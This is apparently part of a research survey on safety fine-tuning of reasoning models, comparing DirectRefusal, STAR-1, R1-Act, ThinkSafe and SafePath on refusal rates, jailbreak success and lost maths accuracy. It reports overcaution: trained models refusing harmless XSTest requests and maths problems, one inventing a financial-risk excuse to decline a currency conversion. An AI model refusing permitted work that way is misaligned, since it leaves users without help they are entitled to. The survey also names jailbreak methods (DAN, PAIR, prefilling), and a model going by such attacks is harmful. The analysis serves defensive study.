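| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
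| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-Act | 21.1 | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-Act, rewritten | 42.3 | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

Rewriting improved average reasoning for all three datasets with little loss of average safety. The main exception is WildJailbreak, where the model gave unsafe responses to 1.2% of requests after training on the original DirectRefusal data and 8.8% after training on the rewritten version.

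Rewriting recovered 77% of the reasoning accuracy lost to DirectRefusal and 58% of the loss from R1-Act, but only 20% of the loss from STAR-1. Even after rewriting, the model remained 9 to 16 points below its original average. If the distribution gap caused most of the loss, either rewriting left much of the gap in place or STAR-1's loss had another source.

Some of the loss on MMLU-Pro seems to come from missing or unreadable answers rather than weaker reasoning. Most of its questions offer ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. A model that scored 4.3% must often have given no answer that the scoring procedure could read. R1-Act's harmful examples leave the answer empty, and the model could have learned to do the same on other questions. But the rewritten examples also leave it empty, and they raised the score to 18.9%.

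On s1.1-32B, average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal data and to 60.1% with the rewritten version. The safety rate was 97.0% with the original and 93.9% with the rewritten version. The rewritten version again protected less well against jailbreaks, with unsafe responses on WildJailbreak rising from 8.4% to 18.0%.

### What else the rewriting changes

Rewriting a training example changes its style as well as its author. In a published STAR-1 example about breaking into a gun safe, the original trace starts with "Okay, so the user is asking" and continues with informal first-person reasoning before the refusal. The rewritten trace is a summary with the labels "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan". Rewritten R1-Act traces also lack this first-person reasoning.

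The s1.1 models write differently when they solve problems. The s1.1-32B trace that Huang and colleagues published starts with "Okay, so" and is full of "Hmm" and "Wait", much like the original STAR-1 text. The rewritten version may therefore be further from the model's usual reasoning style than the original, which could explain why rewriting STAR-1 helped so little.

The original DirectRefusal dataset puts the same six-word thought before all 1,000 refusals. In the published example, the model rewrites that thought as "For safety, I must not answer this question." This is hardly longer, so a longer trace can't explain the improvement. But if the model's wording varied between examples, the new dataset would no longer teach it to open every response with the same sentence.

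Xie and colleagues found that models trained on the original data often repeated such sentences in response to XSTest's harmless requests. They also use this repetition to explain why the models' MATH-500 answers shared so few words with the base model's. The models apparently refused some of the mathematics problems. In those cases the safety tax is a form of over-refusal, and varying the fixed sentence could reduce it, regardless of who wrote the replacement. R1-Act also ends its traces for harmful requests with a fixed sentence, while STAR-1 does not. The three datasets fit this explanation well, since rewriting helped most where the original text was most repetitive.

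Researchers could separate these causes by having a different model rewrite the same examples under the same instructions. If its versions worked just as well, variety would be the likely explanation.

### How Xie and colleagues measured the gap

To measure the distribution gap, Xie and colleagues gave MATH-500 problems to the model before and after safety training and compared the two sets of responses. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measured how many words and phrases the responses shared. Sentence embeddings and BERTScore compared their meaning.

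They then ran two experiments with DirectRefusal. In one, they trained on 100, 300 or 600 original examples. Similarity to the base model fell as the number rose, and reasoning accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%. In the other, they kept the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all. Similarity mostly increased, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

These measurements show how much the training changed the model's answers to mathematics problems, not how far the safety data were from the model's own writing beforehand. A model that starts refusing problems will produce different text and also get the answers wrong, so the correlation would appear whatever caused the change. The experiment with more original examples also involved more training, which would move the weights further with any data.

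The experiment with a fixed total is better evidence, because accuracy rose with the share of rewritten text while the number of examples stayed the same. It confirms that rewriting helps but doesn't show which feature of the rewritten text is responsible. The results also vary between runs. A model trained on 600 original examples had an accuracy of 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other.

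### Ten examples are enough to trigger refusals

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from each original dataset. The table compares the results with those from training on the full sets of about 1,000 examples. Before training, the model had a safety rate of 38.3% and refused none of the harmless XSTest requests.

| Dataset | Safety rate, 10 examples | Safety rate, full set | XSTest not over-refused, 10 examples | XSTest not over-refused, full set |
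|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 89.3 | 99.5 | 51.8 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 30.2 | 49.2 |
| R1-Act | 88.4 | 98.4 | 43.8 | 81.2 |

They conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. The first two columns fit that idea, since ten examples can't teach a model what is dangerous in eight categories of harm. The last two columns are evidence against it. A model that had begun to use its knowledge of harm should still answer harmless questions, but the model trained on ten STAR-1 examples scored only 30.2% on that measure. It had learned to refuse, but showed little sign that it could tell when a refusal was appropriate.

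Training on the full R1-Act dataset gave much better results on harmless requests, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its 100 harmless examples; their ten-example sample had none. They give no XSTest results for models trained on rewritten data, so DGR's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

### Why STAR-1 cost 1 point in one paper and 17 in another

Wang and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.1 points after training five models on STAR-1, while Xie and colleagues measured a loss of 17.1 points for s1.1-7B. The difference remains on the three tests both groups used (GPQA, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro), where the average loss was 1.0 point for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 17.8 points for s1.1-7B.

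In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on STAR-1 as a baseline for their own method.

| | Wang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Five distilled R1 models | s1.1-7B | Three distilled R1 models and four Qwen3 models |
| Weights trained | All | All | A small added set (LoRA) |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
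| Passes through the data | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Output limit in reasoning tests | Protocol of the s1 paper | 5,000 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Average change in reasoning | −1.1 | −17.1 | −0.9 |

The small loss in the last column is partly due to weak training. After LoRA training on STAR-1, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still gave unsafe responses to 47.9% of StrongReject requests, compared with 1.0% after Wang and colleagues trained all its weights. Training that changes a model's refusals so little would probably not change its performance in mathematics much either.

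The learning rate is the most likely reason for the 17-point loss. Xie and colleagues used a rate five times Wang's for the same number of passes. Zhang, Loye and colleagues had found that raising the rate above 5 × 10⁻⁶ made models much worse at reasoning. A distilled R1 model also lost 15 points on GPQA when Huang and colleagues trained it on DirectRefusal at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Another of Xie's own runs supports the same conclusion. They trained s1.1-7B on rewritten DirectRefusal data at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the fixed original weights in compressed form. The safety rate reached 98.7%, and the average reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly above the untrained model's 57.8%. Gentle training can therefore add refusals to this model without measurably reducing its reasoning score. The matching run on the original data isn't a useful comparison, because its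 scores on all three safety tests are identical to the untrained model's, as if the training had no effect.

The base model probably matters too. When Huang and colleagues trained two 32B models on SafeChain at the same learning rate, s1.1-32B lost 7 points on GPQA and the distilled R1 model lost 1. STAR-1's traces came from DeepSeek-R1, whose text the distilled models had already learned to imitate. The distilled models' advantage could therefore come partly from training on text closer to their own. This explanation only works if s1.1-7B writes differently from R1, and the published s1.1-32B trace shows no sign of that.

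The effect of the 5,000-token limit, which could cut off long responses to difficult problems, is harder to assess. On AIME, s1.1-32B solved 8 problems in Xie's tests and 12 in Huang's. A tight limit could explain the lower score, or the difference could be chance. The limit would exaggerate the safety tax if training made the responses longer and understate it if training made them shorter. Xie and colleagues don't report response lengths for these tests.

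Their scoring also gave an unusually low 19.2% on MATH-500 for Qwen's 7B chat model, which had no safety training. Wang and colleagues report 65.2% for a Qwen2.5 chat model of that size. Huang's group and Xie's both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes, but its MATH-500 score fell by 43 points in one case and 18 in the other. The 17-point figure for STAR-1 therefore depends on the training recipe and the way of testing as well as the dataset. Training all the weights of s1.1-7B on the original STAR-1 at 1 × 10⁻⁵ would show how much of the loss came from the learning rate.

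### ThinkSafe and refusal steering

ThinkSafe, which appeared in January 2026, has the model write the whole response itself instead of rewriting a refusal based on someone else's decision and arguments. Lee and colleagues took the requests from SafeChain and discarded its responses. They placed an instruction before each harmful request: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model then wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. It responded to harmless requests without the instruction.

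Lee and colleagues kept only the responses that Llama-Guard labelled safe. The instruction worked so well that this filter removed only 0.2% of the responses to harmful requests from Qwen3-8B and 4.8% of those from Qwen3-0.6B. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had the highest removal rate, at 12.9%.

They then deleted the instruction and used LoRA to fine-tune the model on the original requests paired with its own responses, making three passes through the data. Deliberative alignment also removes the guidance before training, but its guidance is a long policy. The instruction here is two sentences long and already labels the request as harmful.

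Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using the model's own text. Let *p* be the base model's distribution of responses to a request, and *α* the probability that one of them passes the safety filter. Let *p⁺* be the same distribution with the unsafe responses removed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they match. For any training target *q* that contains only safe responses,

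$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^+)$$

The first term is the minimum distance between the model and any target that always responds safely. If the model responds safely 20% of the time, this term is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p⁺*, so the closest safe target is the model's own distribution of safe responses. Text from another model usually increases the distance.

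Sampling from *p⁺* directly is slow when *α* is small, which is why ThinkSafe adds the refusal instruction. The instruction changes the mix of safe responses, so it adds some distance of its own. If *λ* is the share of harmful requests, the advantage of ThinkSafe over another model's responses is

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,(G_h - H)$$

where *G_b* and *G_h* are the extra distances of the other model's responses on harmless and harmful requests, and *H* is the extra distance due to steering. ThinkSafe comes out ahead unless steering distorts the refusals a great deal. The result concerns only the training text. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a closer target doesn't guarantee better reasoning afterwards.

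They also measured how predictable the training text was to the untrained model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. This checks the gap more directly than comparing mathematics answers after training. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's examples, which the model wrote itself, and 7.35 on STAR-1's. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 65% and 14%.

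### ThinkSafe compared with distilled data

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with existing datasets, again using LoRA. In the table, the unsafe rate is the average across HarmBench (another collection of harmful requests), StrongReject and WildJailbreak. The reasoning score is the average across AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA, with eight responses sampled per problem.

| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe, SafeChain | Unsafe, STAR-1 | Unsafe, ThinkSafe | Reasoning before | Reasoning, SafeChain | Reasoning, STAR-1 | Reasoning, ThinkSafe |
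|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6 | 60.4 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 45.0 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 | 49.6 | 30.6 | 22.5 | 64.9 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 | 41.5 | 24.9 | 5.8 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 38.9 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| R1-1.5B | 67.0 | 61.0 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| R1-7B | 57.9 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 39.2 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
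| R1-8B | 52.0 | 44.4 | 14.1 | 24.9 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe produced the safest version of every model except R1-8B and raised the average reasoning score by 1.1 points, while SafeChain and STAR-1 lowered it by 1.5 and 0.9 points. ThinkSafe models refused only 0.4% to 6.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest. The method also worked on larger models. It cut Qwen3-32B's unsafe responses to WildJailbreak from 36.5% to 7.2% without hurting its reasoning.

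ThinkSafe cut the rate of unsafe responses by about 80% on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but by only 17% to 52% on the distilled R1 models. R1-1.5B still responded unsafely to 74% of StrongReject requests. Lee and colleagues note that their method relies on the model's existing knowledge of harm, which may be more limited in a model with little earlier safety training.

The comparison with STAR-1 is uneven, because ThinkSafe's models were trained on up to 120,000 examples, counting repeats, and STAR-1's on 5,000. SafeChain is a fairer match, with the same requests and number of passes. But that comparison still changes two things at once, because SafeChain's responses came from a different model and that model was not instructed to refuse.

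Steering accounts for most of the safety gain. Training on a model's own words does little for safety if the text shows only what the model already does. Lee and colleagues also had each model respond to the requests without the refusal instruction, and kept a request only if all five of its responses were safe, as in SafeChain. Training Qwen3-8B on these responses raised their combined failure rate (the average of the three unsafe rates and the XSTest refusal rate) from 19.6% to 21.3%, while training it on steered responses lowered the rate to 4.5%.

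### Whether the writer makes the difference

The most direct test of the hypothesis keeps the requests and the steering fixed and changes only which model writes the examples. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-1.5B each write a dataset, then trained each model on the other's. Both lost reasoning ability, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points. Swapping datasets between Qwen3-8B and R1-7B also damaged both models.

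Foreign text alone can't explain Qwen3-1.7B's loss of 22.6 points, because the model lost only 3.9 points when trained on SafeChain's original responses, which a much larger DeepSeek model wrote. R1-1.5B is a weaker reasoner than Qwen3-1.7B, and its dataset includes its long answers to harmless requests, so Qwen3-1.7B may have learned to reason worse by copying them. But copying a weaker model can't explain why R1-1.5B also lost accuracy after learning from a stronger one. The exchange therefore supports the hypothesis, though foreign text probably caused only part of the largest loss.

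Training a model on its own text can also greatly reduce its reasoning score. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning traces from the refusals and left the harmless examples unchanged. Qwen3-4B then scored 57.8% on reasoning, compared with 77.2% when the refusals kept their traces. The model had written all of the training data, but it would rarely refuse without first producing a trace. How far an example is from the model's normal behaviour seems to matter more than who wrote it.

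### ThinkSafe compared with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model also learns from its own text, but it writes new responses throughout training. Lee and colleagues tested two such methods on Qwen3-0.6B. In GRPO, the model writes eight responses to each request, and training makes those that score better on safety and correct formatting more likely. In on-policy self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model is given the refusal instruction and guides each token that the trained model writes.

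A variant of ThinkSafe trains the model to match the base model's probabilities for every possible next token on harmless requests. The table gives the combined failure rate (lower is better) and the total time, including data generation.

| Qwen3-0.6B | Combined failure rate | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with probability matching | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
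| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

All four methods use the model's own text and kept the reasoning score within about a point of where it started, which fits the hypothesis. ThinkSafe's advantage is speed, since it generates its dataset only once and took about a seventh as long as GRPO. The comparison covers only the smallest model and one set of training choices, so a longer GRPO run or a different reward might have produced a safer model.

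## SafePath, a trained eight-token safety primer

ThinkSafe trains a model on every token of examples the model wrote itself. SafePath, which Jeung and colleagues released in May 2025, trains a model on only the eight-token primer "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the model to write the rest. A few minutes of this training made two distilled R1 models much safer. The 7B model kept its accuracy in mathematics, but the 8B model lost some.

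### Training on eight tokens

Each safety example contains a harmful request, the opening think tag and the primer. There is no closing tag, so the model doesn't learn to stop reasoning after one sentence. Jeung and colleagues describe the loss in words. If *H* is the set of harmful requests and *p*₁ to *p*₈ are the tokens of the primer, it has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{primer}}(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in H}\ \sum_{t=1}^{8} \log \pi_\theta(p_t \mid x, p_{<t})$$

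In ordinary imitation, the inner sum runs over every token of the trace and answer. SafeChain's responses average 1,049 tokens, so one pass through its 40,000 examples trains a model on about 42 million tokens, compared with the 3,200 tokens used to train the 7B SafePath model.

The primer is the same for every request, so its loss can fall almost to zero. In a hypothetical case, the untrained model gives two of the eight tokens a probability of 0.01 and the other six a probability of 0.5, for a total loss of 13.4 per request. When training has raised all eight probabilities to 0.99, the loss is 0.08, and further examples barely change the weights. Full safe traces differ between requests, and no model can predict their every word, so their loss stays well above zero and each step keeps adjusting the weights.

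After the eight-token primer, the model generates the rest of the response itself. In SafePath, the distribution gap that ThinkSafe is designed to narrow across a whole response therefore affects only the primer.

The drawback is that the model has to infer what "safety" means. In one published example, a user asks how to make a toxic gas at home. The model writes the primer and then recommends careful handling and good ventilation, as if the concern were a laboratory accident. It declines to explain how to make the gas only after that, and its answer is a one-line refusal.

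### The mathematics examples

A model trained only on harmful requests has no reason to save the primer for them, since writing it before every request would lower the loss just as well. SafePath therefore allows for a second training set of ordinary mathematics problems, each with a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1. If a share *α* of the examples are harmful requests, and *M* is the set of problems *x* with full solutions *y*, the combined loss is

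$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim H}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{8} \log \pi_\theta(p_t \mid x, p_{<t})\right] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim M}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The harmful requests come from WildJailbreak. For the 7B model, Jeung and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and no mathematics problems (*α* = 1), which took 100 steps at four examples a step. For the 8B model, they used 40 harmful requests and 40 mathematics problems (*α* = 0.5), which took 20 steps. Both runs used each example once, at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵.

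The 8B model thus learned from 320 primer tokens and 40 complete solutions, which probably contained far more text than the primers. Only the 7B model trained on the eight tokens alone.

The researchers varied the mixing ratio, *α*, on the 8B model. Eight harmful requests, or 10% of the examples, were enough to produce a large drop in harmful responses to BeaverTails. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell by about 1%. Both measures then stayed roughly level up to *α* = 1. The researchers conclude that the method is not sensitive to the ratio.

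That conclusion holds for safety, but ARC-Challenge is a poor test of whether the mathematics examples protect long reasoning. When the same researchers trained the 7B model on DirectRefusal, its ARC-Challenge score fell by 1.4 points while its AIME score fell by 20. A ratio that badly damaged competition mathematics could therefore barely change the ARC-Challenge score. The two main models don't show whether the mathematics examples help either, because the MATH-500 score fell for the model trained with them but not for the one trained without them.

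### Results against DirectRefusal and SafeChain

Jeung and colleagues also trained the same two models on DirectRefusal (DR) and SafeChain (SC) to compare them with SafePath (SP). The table gives their figures from May 2025. Lower is better for harmful scores and jailbreak success rates, and higher is better for reasoning scores.

| Test | 7B before | 7B + SP | 7B + SC | 7B + DR | 8B before | 8B + SP | 8B + SC | 8B + DR |
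|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, harmful | 49.2 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 20.8 |
| BeaverTails, harmful | 41.4 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 7.7 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| DAN jailbreaks | 79.0 | 8.3 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 82.7 | 5.7 | 57.0 | 66.7 |
| PAIR jailbreaks | 66.3 | 27.5 | 66.3 | 63.8 | 95.0 | 26.3 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| Trigger jailbreaks | 45.0 | 3.0 | 27.3 | 34.8 | 50.8 | 2.0 | 35.5 | 38.8 |
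| Multilingual jailbreaks | 9.0 | 4.7 | 34.3 | 19.2 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 62.9 | 19.3 |
| Prefilling jailbreaks | 26.2 | 18.6 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 8.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 |
| MATH-500 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 85.0 | 90.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 54.6 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 38.9 | 44.4 | 48.0 | 43.4 | 41.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| MBPP | 47.2 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 50.2 | 43.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

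SafePath has the lowest figure in every safety row for both models. Its training requests came from neither StrongReject nor BeaverTails, so the caution it learned carries over to other sets of harmful questions. The zero on StrongReject is based on 60 requests, so the true rate of harmful responses could be as high as about 5%.

SafePath cut the average jailbreak success rate on the 8B model from 52.6% to 8.8%. The researchers report this 83.3% relative reduction in the paper's summary as the share of jailbreak attempts blocked. The PAIR attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time against both models, which they list as a limitation.

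The two baselines look weak in this comparison. Huang and colleagues used DirectRefusal to reduce the BeaverTails harmful scores of three 32B models to between 0.8 and 6.3, while the scores here, from the same project's classifier, are 32.1 and 16.5. This comparison used refusals from a different collection, smaller models, and a learning rate no more than two-fifths of Huang's. A stronger DirectRefusal baseline would probably have narrowed SafePath's lead in safety, though it might have reduced accuracy further.

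Jeung and colleagues also adapted three safety methods from ordinary chat models to the 8B model. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on harmful responses and subtracts the resulting change in weights. Negative preference optimization directly lowers the probability of harmful responses, and circuit breakers disrupt the internal activations that accompany them. On average, jailbreaks succeeded against these models 49.4%, 36.7% and 62.1% of the time, respectively, compared with 8.8% for SafePath. Circuit breakers made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks than it had been before training.

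The main results include no test of over-refusal. This matters most for the 7B model, which was trained without harmless examples and could have become safer partly by refusing more requests of all kinds.

### Whether SafePath preserves reasoning

Jeung and colleagues write in their NeurIPS 2025 abstract that SafePath reduces harmful outputs "while maintaining reasoning performance". The 7B results fit that description. With SafePath, the model solved two fewer of the 500 MATH-500 problems, the same number of AIME problems, and seven fewer of the 198 GPQA questions, which is well within sampling error. DirectRefusal lowered the same model's scores by about 10 points on MATH-500 and 16 on GPQA.

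The 8B model, by contrast, fell from 90.4% to 84.0% on MATH-500, a loss of 32 problems. It solved 15 AIME problems instead of 16 and gained 3.6 points on GPQA. If the two MATH-500 scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is 2.1 points, so the drop is about three standard errors. This is the best-supported change in reasoning in the 8B SafePath results, but the paper's discussion of its main results covers AIME instead.

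SafePath also scored below both rivals on MATH-500, by 2.6 and 2.2 points. Those gaps are only about one standard error, so SafePath may not be worse than DirectRefusal or SafeChain on this test, but it shows no advantage. Averaged over the four reasoning tests, the 8B model scored 56.2% with SafePath and 52.1% with SafeChain, and four AIME problems account for 3.3 points of that lead.

Every method the researchers tried on the 8B model lowered its MATH-500 score. The three methods adapted from chat models left it between 84.0% and 86.0%, close to the results for SafePath, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. The 6-point drop is unlikely to be explained by a slightly lucky run of the untrained model, which would inflate all six losses by the same amount, because the standard error of that score is only 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights of the same model on STAR-1 and its MATH-500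 score rose by 0.4 points, which is evidence against the idea that further training of any kind easily disturbs this model.

Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause either. The 8B model took 3,856 seconds on MATH-500 after SafePath training, compared with 3,694 before. Clock time is a rough measure of reasoning length, but it does show when a model stops early. After DirectRefusal training, the 7B model finished MATH-500 in 447 seconds instead of 1,244, and AIME in 171 instead of 1,056. This supports the earlier suspicion that DirectRefusal damages reasoning by teaching models to stop thinking too soon.

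The paper's more cautious wording, that SafePath preserves "most of the reasoning ability", fairly summarizes both models together. Only two models were tested, with different training sets, so we can't tell which is typical.

### Where the saving in training time comes from

Training the 8B model took 1.5 minutes with SafePath, compared with 461.7 for SafeChain and 435.1 for DirectRefusal. For the 7B model, the times were 4.1, 542.3 and 509.5 minutes respectively. Jeung and colleagues attribute the shorter training time partly to training on only eight tokens, but their figures suggest that almost all of the difference comes from running fewer steps. They trained the 8B model for 20 steps with SafePath and 10,000 with each of the other methods. Each SafePath step on that model was slower, at about 4.4 seconds compared with 2.8 for SafeChain, perhaps because the mathematics solutions are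 long or because the total includes startup time.

The 300-fold difference in training compute therefore mostly reflects when training was stopped. STAR-1 needed only 40 updates, and ten of its examples were enough to make s1.1-7B refuse nearly every harmful request. The 10,000-step runs therefore don't show the minimum compute the rival methods need. SafePath still saves work in another way, because it doesn't require generating or filtering safe traces.

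While developing ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues trained SafePath on ThinkSafe's much larger set of requests, adding the primer only to the harmful ones. SafePath's average rate of harmful responses was 11.5%, compared with 4.5% for ThinkSafe. The comparison comes from the creators of a competing method, but SafePath's training loss gives a reason to expect this result. Once a model reliably writes the eight tokens, extra examples can still teach it which requests call for them, but not how to reason afterwards. ThinkSafe's examples, by contrast, continue to the end of the refusal.

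### How often the primer appears

Each training example contains the primer once, at the start of the trace. The 8B model repeated it on dangerous requests and sometimes on harmless ones.

| Test | Average appearances of the primer per request |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.22 |
| StrongReject | 1.71 |
| PAIR | Over 8 |

Jeung and colleagues regard the repetition as an emergent safeguard, in which the model returns to the primer whenever its reasoning begins to turn unsafe. The model does repeat the primer more often under harder attacks. If this interpretation is right, the model can use the primer throughout its reasoning, even though it was trained to produce it in only one position.

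The published PAIR example suggests that the model may avoid harmful content because it gets stuck repeating itself, rather than because it has checked its reasoning. The request is for an essay in favour of racial discrimination. The model writes the primer, adds some general remarks about using AI properly, writes the primer again, and then repeats one of its earlier sentences almost word for word. It never mentions discrimination in the trace. In the answer, it writes the primer again instead of clearly refusing. Language models often fall into such loops because a phrase that has just appeared becomes more likely to appear again.

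The average reported for PAIR may also combine primer counts from several attempts at the same request. To test whether the model repeats the primer as a safety check or is stuck in a loop, a researcher could stop the trace just before each repetition and let a copy of the model without the primer training continue from there. If the repetitions prevent harm, those continuations should turn harmful more often than continuations from other points in the same traces.

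The average of 0.22 primers per problem on MATH-500 comes to about 110 primers over 500 problems, so up to a fifth of the problems received one, even though half of this model's training examples were mathematics without a primer. These primers probably explain some of the safety tax, the 6.4 points of accuracy lost on MATH-500. The untrained version of the method, which puts the phrase before every problem, lowered the same model's accuracy there by 9.8 points, so a primer on a fifth of the problems should lower it by about 2 points. The remaining loss of more than 4 points would then come from some other effect of the training, or from chance.

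One of the paper's examples shows how a stray primer can do harm. The problem is to convert a million lire to dollars, given that a scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in America. After the primer, the trace includes a warning about using accurate exchange rates, advice to use a reliable bank, and an approximate rate of 1,000 lire to the dollar, which gives the wrong result of $1,000. In its answer, the model then calculates a rate of 800 lire to the dollar and gets the correct result of $1,250.

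Jeung and colleagues present this as a case in which the primer leaves reasoning intact. The final answer is right, but the think block contributed nothing to it. The primer had turned the trace towards financial caution, and the problem was easy enough for the model to solve afterwards in three lines. The model would be more likely to fail on a harder problem, where it needs the trace to find the method.

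### Changing the wording

The researchers also trained the 8B model on two other phrases, with the same settings, to test whether any cautious opening would work. CautionPath uses "I think it's a harmful request", and RefusalPath uses "I can't answer this question for safety reasons".

| 8B model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | BeaverTails, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.4 | 44.4 | 53.3 | 36.2 |
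| SafePath | 84.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 7.7 |
| CautionPath | 47.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 | 2.7 |
| RefusalPath | 75.8 | 42.9 | 36.7 | 2.0 |

Both phrases reduced harmful responses by 5 or 6 points more than SafePath did, but they made the model much worse at mathematics. After training with CautionPath, the model failed 214 of the 452 MATH-500 problems it had solved before training, and with RefusalPath it failed 73.

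On the gelato problem, the CautionPath model wrote its phrase, closed the think block and answered that it shouldn't help. The RefusalPath model wrote its phrase, made up the justification that currency conversions carry "a risk of financial loss or legal issues", and declined to give financial advice.

Both models were continuing from their own opening sentence. "I think it's a harmful request" is a conclusion that is usually followed by a refusal, so little reasoning remains, and a model that does keep reasoning will tend to justify what it has already written. "Let's think about safety first" leaves the conclusion open, so whether the next sentence is more likely to identify a danger or rule one out still depends on the request. The word "first" also implies that another step will follow, such as solving the problem if the request is a mathematics question.

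A phrase can only do this damage on problems where the model writes it. Suppose it appears on a share *f* of harmless problems, and the model then gives up on a share *g* of those it would otherwise have solved. If accuracy was *A* before, it becomes roughly

$$A' = A\,(1 - f g)$$

For CautionPath, 47.6 = 90.4 × (1 − *fg*) gives *fg* = 0.47, so the phrase must have appeared on nearly half of the MATH-500 problems even if the model gave up every time it wrote it. For RefusalPath, the product is 0.16. The argument about conclusions concerns only *g*, but the published scores give only the product, so some of CautionPath's greater loss could come from a phrase that spreads more easily to harmless requests.

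Differences in *f* would also help explain two oddities in the table. First, RefusalPath did less damage than CautionPath, although an outright refusal is more final than a suspicion of harm and should have done more. Second, neither phrase had much effect on GPQA, where the drops of 3.0 and 1.5 points are within sampling error. A model that refused half of the GPQA questions would have lost far more. The CautionPath phrase must have been common on competition mathematics and rare on graduate science questions, but the experiment did not test why. Placing each phrase by hand before the same problems would fix *f* at 1 and measure *g* alone.

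R1-Act's traces give a verdict in almost the same words as CautionPath, yet training on them did not lower the 8B model's average reasoning score. CautionPath fixes the verdict in advance, whereas R1-Act's can be "harmful" or "not harmful", and its training data includes harmless requests that call for the latter. The model therefore has to read the request before it can complete the sentence. A verdict in the trace therefore need not stop the reasoning, provided that the model reaches it after reading the request and has learned that either verdict is possible.

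## Primers and reminders added while the model runs

SafePath trains a model to write its own primer, but an operator with access to the think block can also insert the primer directly. The same access lets an operator empty the think block, prolong the reasoning, or interrupt it with a reminder. These methods need no dataset or training, but they can lower accuracy in mathematics and often increase refusals of harmless requests.

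### How an operator writes into the think block

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. The software running a reasoning model normally gives it the user's request followed by the opening think tag, and the model continues from there. To add a primer, the software appends the phrase after the tag before the model generates anything. If *x* is the request, *s* the phrase and *r* the reasoning trace, each token of the trace now comes from

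$$\pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, s, r_{<t}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

The weights *θ* are the same in both expressions. To insert a phrase later, the software checks the trace as it grows, pauses generation at a chosen point, appends the phrase and lets the model continue.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (Wu et al., 2025) describes inserting text into a model's reasoning as a general way to control it. In the simplest version, text is inserted when a trigger string appears. The opening think tag triggers an insertion at the start, the closing tag triggers one at the end, and words such as "wait" or "hmm" trigger one in between.

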